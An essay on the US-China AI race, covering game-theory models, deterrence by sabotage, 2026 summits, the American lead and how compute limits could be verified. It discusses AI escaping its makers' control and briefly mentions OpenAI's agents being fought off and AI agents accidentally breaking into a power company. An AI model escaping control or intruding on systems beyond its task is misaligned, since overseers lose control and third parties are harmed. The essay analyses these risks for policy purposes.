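Suppose a state values the outcome at 4 if both sides go slowly, 3 if it hurries alone, 2 if both hurry and 0 if it goes slowly alone. If it thinks its rival will go slowly with probability *p*, going slowly is worth 4*p* and hurrying is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Going slowly is better once *p* is above two thirds, so the state needs to be fairly confident in its rival but not certain. If hurrying alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Hurrying is then better even if the state is sure that its rival will go slowly, so an agreement also needs penalties or rewards.

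The dilemma the two governments face depends on what they believe. Trump seems to accept the first assumption, that the winner takes everything, since he told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He doesn't share the fear of losing control of AI, but the danger of war doesn't depend on that fear. If China's leaders also think the winner takes everything, they have a motive to stop the United States by force, even if the AI would have obeyed its makers. Someone who accepts the first assumption but doesn't fear rogue AI should find this the most persuasive part of Katzke and Futerman's case.

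Their conclusion that cooperation is achievable is less certain. Two states in a trust dilemma can keep racing indefinitely, because neither gains by slowing down first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds something similar in a model of two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. At intermediate levels of danger, it is stable for both companies to race and also stable for both to hold back. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient companies all favour holding back. Yet racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

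Racing also reduces what safety research can achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI is safe only while its ability stays within the range its developer knows how to handle. Researchers can use today's AI systems to extend that range, but if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to use each system before a stronger and more dangerous one replaces it. A state that expects AI to help solve the safety problem therefore has a particular reason not to race.

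Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026) similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments improve on Anna Salamon's remark that nobody profits if an AI kills everyone, because they give a government that hopes to win reasons for restraint. They still persuade only a government that thinks the dangers are large.

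### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to restrain each other, even without trust, by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now at Meta. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and are not recommending attacks.

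The threat is plausible because states can already carry it out. A cyber-attack could spoil a training run or damage a data centre's cooling system, and missiles could destroy the building. If each government expected such an attack, neither would gain by starting a project that alarmed the other. Deterrence could then restrain both even if neither believed that AI might escape control.

However, nuclear deterrence responds to an event that nobody can miss. To stop a rival's AI project, a state would have to act before the project was finished, on uncertain evidence about software inside a guarded building. If it were willing to attack when it was 20 per cent sure that a rival was about to gain decisive power, four out of five attacks made at that level of confidence would be mistakes. An attack might also achieve little if the developer kept copies of the model elsewhere, and the victim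 might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fear of sabotage would also encourage both sides to hide their projects or move them underground.

Deterrence therefore needs much of the same knowledge as a treaty. Each side must know where the other's largest projects are and roughly how advanced they are. Without it, the threat of sabotage could start the war that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

### What the two governments have agreed

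American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no way to check compliance, but both governments put it in writing.

They were also competing over chips. In October 2022 Biden's administration stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and tightened the rules in later years. Trump partly loosened them, and Chinese companies may now buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

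Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views from Stanford University, mentions the "uncertain promise" of the channels for dialogue announced there. Talks on AI became more definite in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other about AI incidents that affect national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade talks. They had already discussed AI outside those talks, in Geneva two years earlier.

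Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. A statement by China's foreign ministry, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. The countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange in November 2026, and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet has the same points but uses Trump's term, "super intelligence". Neither government promised to slow anything down. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

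The two leaders differed more in their remarks that week than the written statements did. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump wrote before their meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he told journalists on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Two days later, a Chinese spokesman said his government was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

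Officials had held technical discussions by 10 November, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was nothing to announce and called the discussions "a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. The same day, Bessent described plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release, preserving human control and reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

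Public reports show no meeting of the AI dialogue by the end of November. Officials may have met quietly, and the technical discussions could have covered some of the same subjects. But the governments did disclose meetings of other groups. The Board of Trade, which the leaders had agreed to create in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Naval and air safety talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (Global Times, *China, US militaries hold working group meeting*, 2026), and a group on farm trade met in Beijing the following week (Anews, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026).

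On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore leading the talks on the dangers of AI while his department tightened controls on Chinese AI.

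Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI.

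The most specific news came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The leaders could have written it down, since they had just issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

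| Meeting | In writing | Only in remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue, due to meet in November; a channel for incidents | Trump: no brakes on American AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's own account: more cooperation on AI; AI to stay under human control | Bessent: a human must be involved in major military operations. Trump, to Fox News: both leaders want regulations |

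The Shenzhen promise concerns how armies use AI, so it would not slow the development of more capable models even if both governments honoured it. It is also vague, since an officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within seconds is arguably still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

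### How large the American lead is

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind". China's statements on the Washington and Shenzhen summits give no estimate, though it complains that American export controls hold its companies back.

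Independent estimates of the gap between models are smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. That estimate comes from tests of public models only, and it predates the models that caused alarm in the summer. It also compares models, while Bessent was describing a gap in chips. A country with worse chips can keep up for a while by using more of them, copying methods or renting computers abroad. In July, Chinese models were good enough that Hugging Face's staff used one to fight off OpenAI's agents, after safeguards stopped the staff from using closed American models.

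Trump treats America's lead as a reason not to slow down, but in the race model a lead allows the front runner to be careful. If the gap really is a year, American developers could spend several months on safety tests and still be ahead. A seven-month pause would use up the whole lead if the gap is only seven months and China didn't slow down too. Amodei called for a slower pace in September while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

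Export controls probably increase both the lead and the enmity, which have opposite effects on safety in the model. Suppose they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, which makes a disaster more likely. With a small enough rise in enmity, the controls could make a disaster less likely. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a government that wants controls to reduce the danger has to use the extra time for caution.

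### What a slowdown would have to verify

A channel for reporting incidents can operate without inspectors, since each government decides what to report. But under an agreement to slow down, each government would need evidence that the other was not secretly training a more powerful system. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its germ weapons programme under a treaty that nobody could check.

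The simplest limit would be on the size of training runs. The two countries could agree, for example, that nobody would use more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, without permission. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used from 2023, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 29,000 chips about 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Such a run would be hard to hide completely, but much easier to hide than a hydrogen bomb test.

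Inspectors would have to follow three things.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could therefore count most new chips at the factory. Chips that companies have already sold or smuggled, or that China makes itself, would be harder to trace. A chip could help prove its location by replying to a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away.

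Satellites can photograph large data centres under construction, and the power lines and cooling equipment give a rough idea of their size. A photograph can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. A state could also divide a training run among several smaller sites, though that would slow it somewhat.

**Training runs.** In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full log of the run, and an inspector could repeat short stretches of it to see whether the log was honest. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If 1 per cent of the chips on a register were taking part in a forbidden run, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them is

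1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that the register is complete and that nobody can forge a chip's record, but neither is true today. Donald Mahley's objection to inspecting germ laboratories also applies to data centres, since inspectors who visit a declared one learn nothing about an undeclared one.

At present, each government can probably find the other's largest data centres and estimate how much computing power they hold. It can also trace some chip sales through customs and company records. It cannot see what a data centre is computing unless the owner cooperates, and no international body has the right to ask. Researchers are working on ways to prove what a chip has done without revealing the model, but no two states have used them to enforce an agreement.

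A limit on training runs would also be incomplete. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so the two sides would have to lower the limit regularly. Thousands of copies of an existing model could also work on designing the next one without a single large training run. An agreement meant to slow AI that improves itself would have to cover how companies use their computers as well as what they train.

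In the trust dilemma example, verification only has to convince each state that the other is more than two-thirds likely to be keeping the agreement. But the two governments would have to reveal a lot to each other, and Trump said of American AI in September, "I'm not looking to open it up." Inspections might also carry a risk, because in the race model, knowing that a rival is close can make both sides more reckless. The teams in that model can't make agreements, though, so we can infer little from it about inspections carried out under one. Inspectors could also reveal the total computing power in use without revealing how good the models are.

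At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei suggested that governments proceed gradually. They would start with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and later a global system of alerts. The order is sensible, but biological weapons are a difficult first example, because countries have tried and failed since the 1990s to agree on how to verify the existing ban on them.

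### The six questions for two rivals

Both governments have had warning of the danger. The break-ins of 2026 were public, and executives told the Security Council, where both countries have a permanent seat, about a threat to global security. But neither government can easily see how carefully the other is working or how close it is to a dangerous model.

It is hard to know what the leaders believe. Xi talks about human control at almost every meeting, but this also helps him present China as the responsible power. In July, China launched its own international organisation for AI with 29 countries. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and that people had to be careful with it. Neither has accepted a limit on his own country's developers for the other's sake, which would be much better evidence of belief than a speech.

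American and Chinese interests overlap where an incident could hurt both countries. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, it might look like an American attack, and a call from Washington could prevent retaliation. This shared interest probably explains why an incident channel was easier to agree on than a slower pace of AI development. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult.

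Rivalry has shaped almost everything the two governments have done so far. The Super Intelligence Force's first stated purpose is to keep America ahead. The American government tightened its chip rules in the same week as a friendly summit, and China is spending heavily to do without American chips. But unlike America and the Soviet Union under Truman and Stalin, America and China trade on a large scale, and Trump and Xi visit each other and call themselves friends. In the model's terms, the enmity between them may be well below 1, although it could rise quickly in a crisis over Taiwan.

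The two countries' response is not sufficient. By the end of November they had promised each other a dialogue and a telephone line, but it was not clear that either was working. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline, and they had it working within another three. They signed a test ban after agreeing to the hotline and before it was working, so a small step between rivals can lead to a larger one. But the test ban followed years of negotiation and was easy to check from abroad.

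Officials did most of the visible work. Bessent pursued the incident channel while the president was publicly rejecting international control of AI, and he saw the danger of a misunderstanding without needing a mass campaign. But people outside government had done much of the preparation. Since 2023 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have met privately to propose limits that no AI system should cross. Amodei and Sam Altman both called for shared incident reporting the day before the Washington summit began in earnest. Their speeches can't have prompted Bessent's proposal, which he had already made, but researchers had been discussing such a channel for years. Nobody outside government has yet persuaded either country to offer the other a slowdown.
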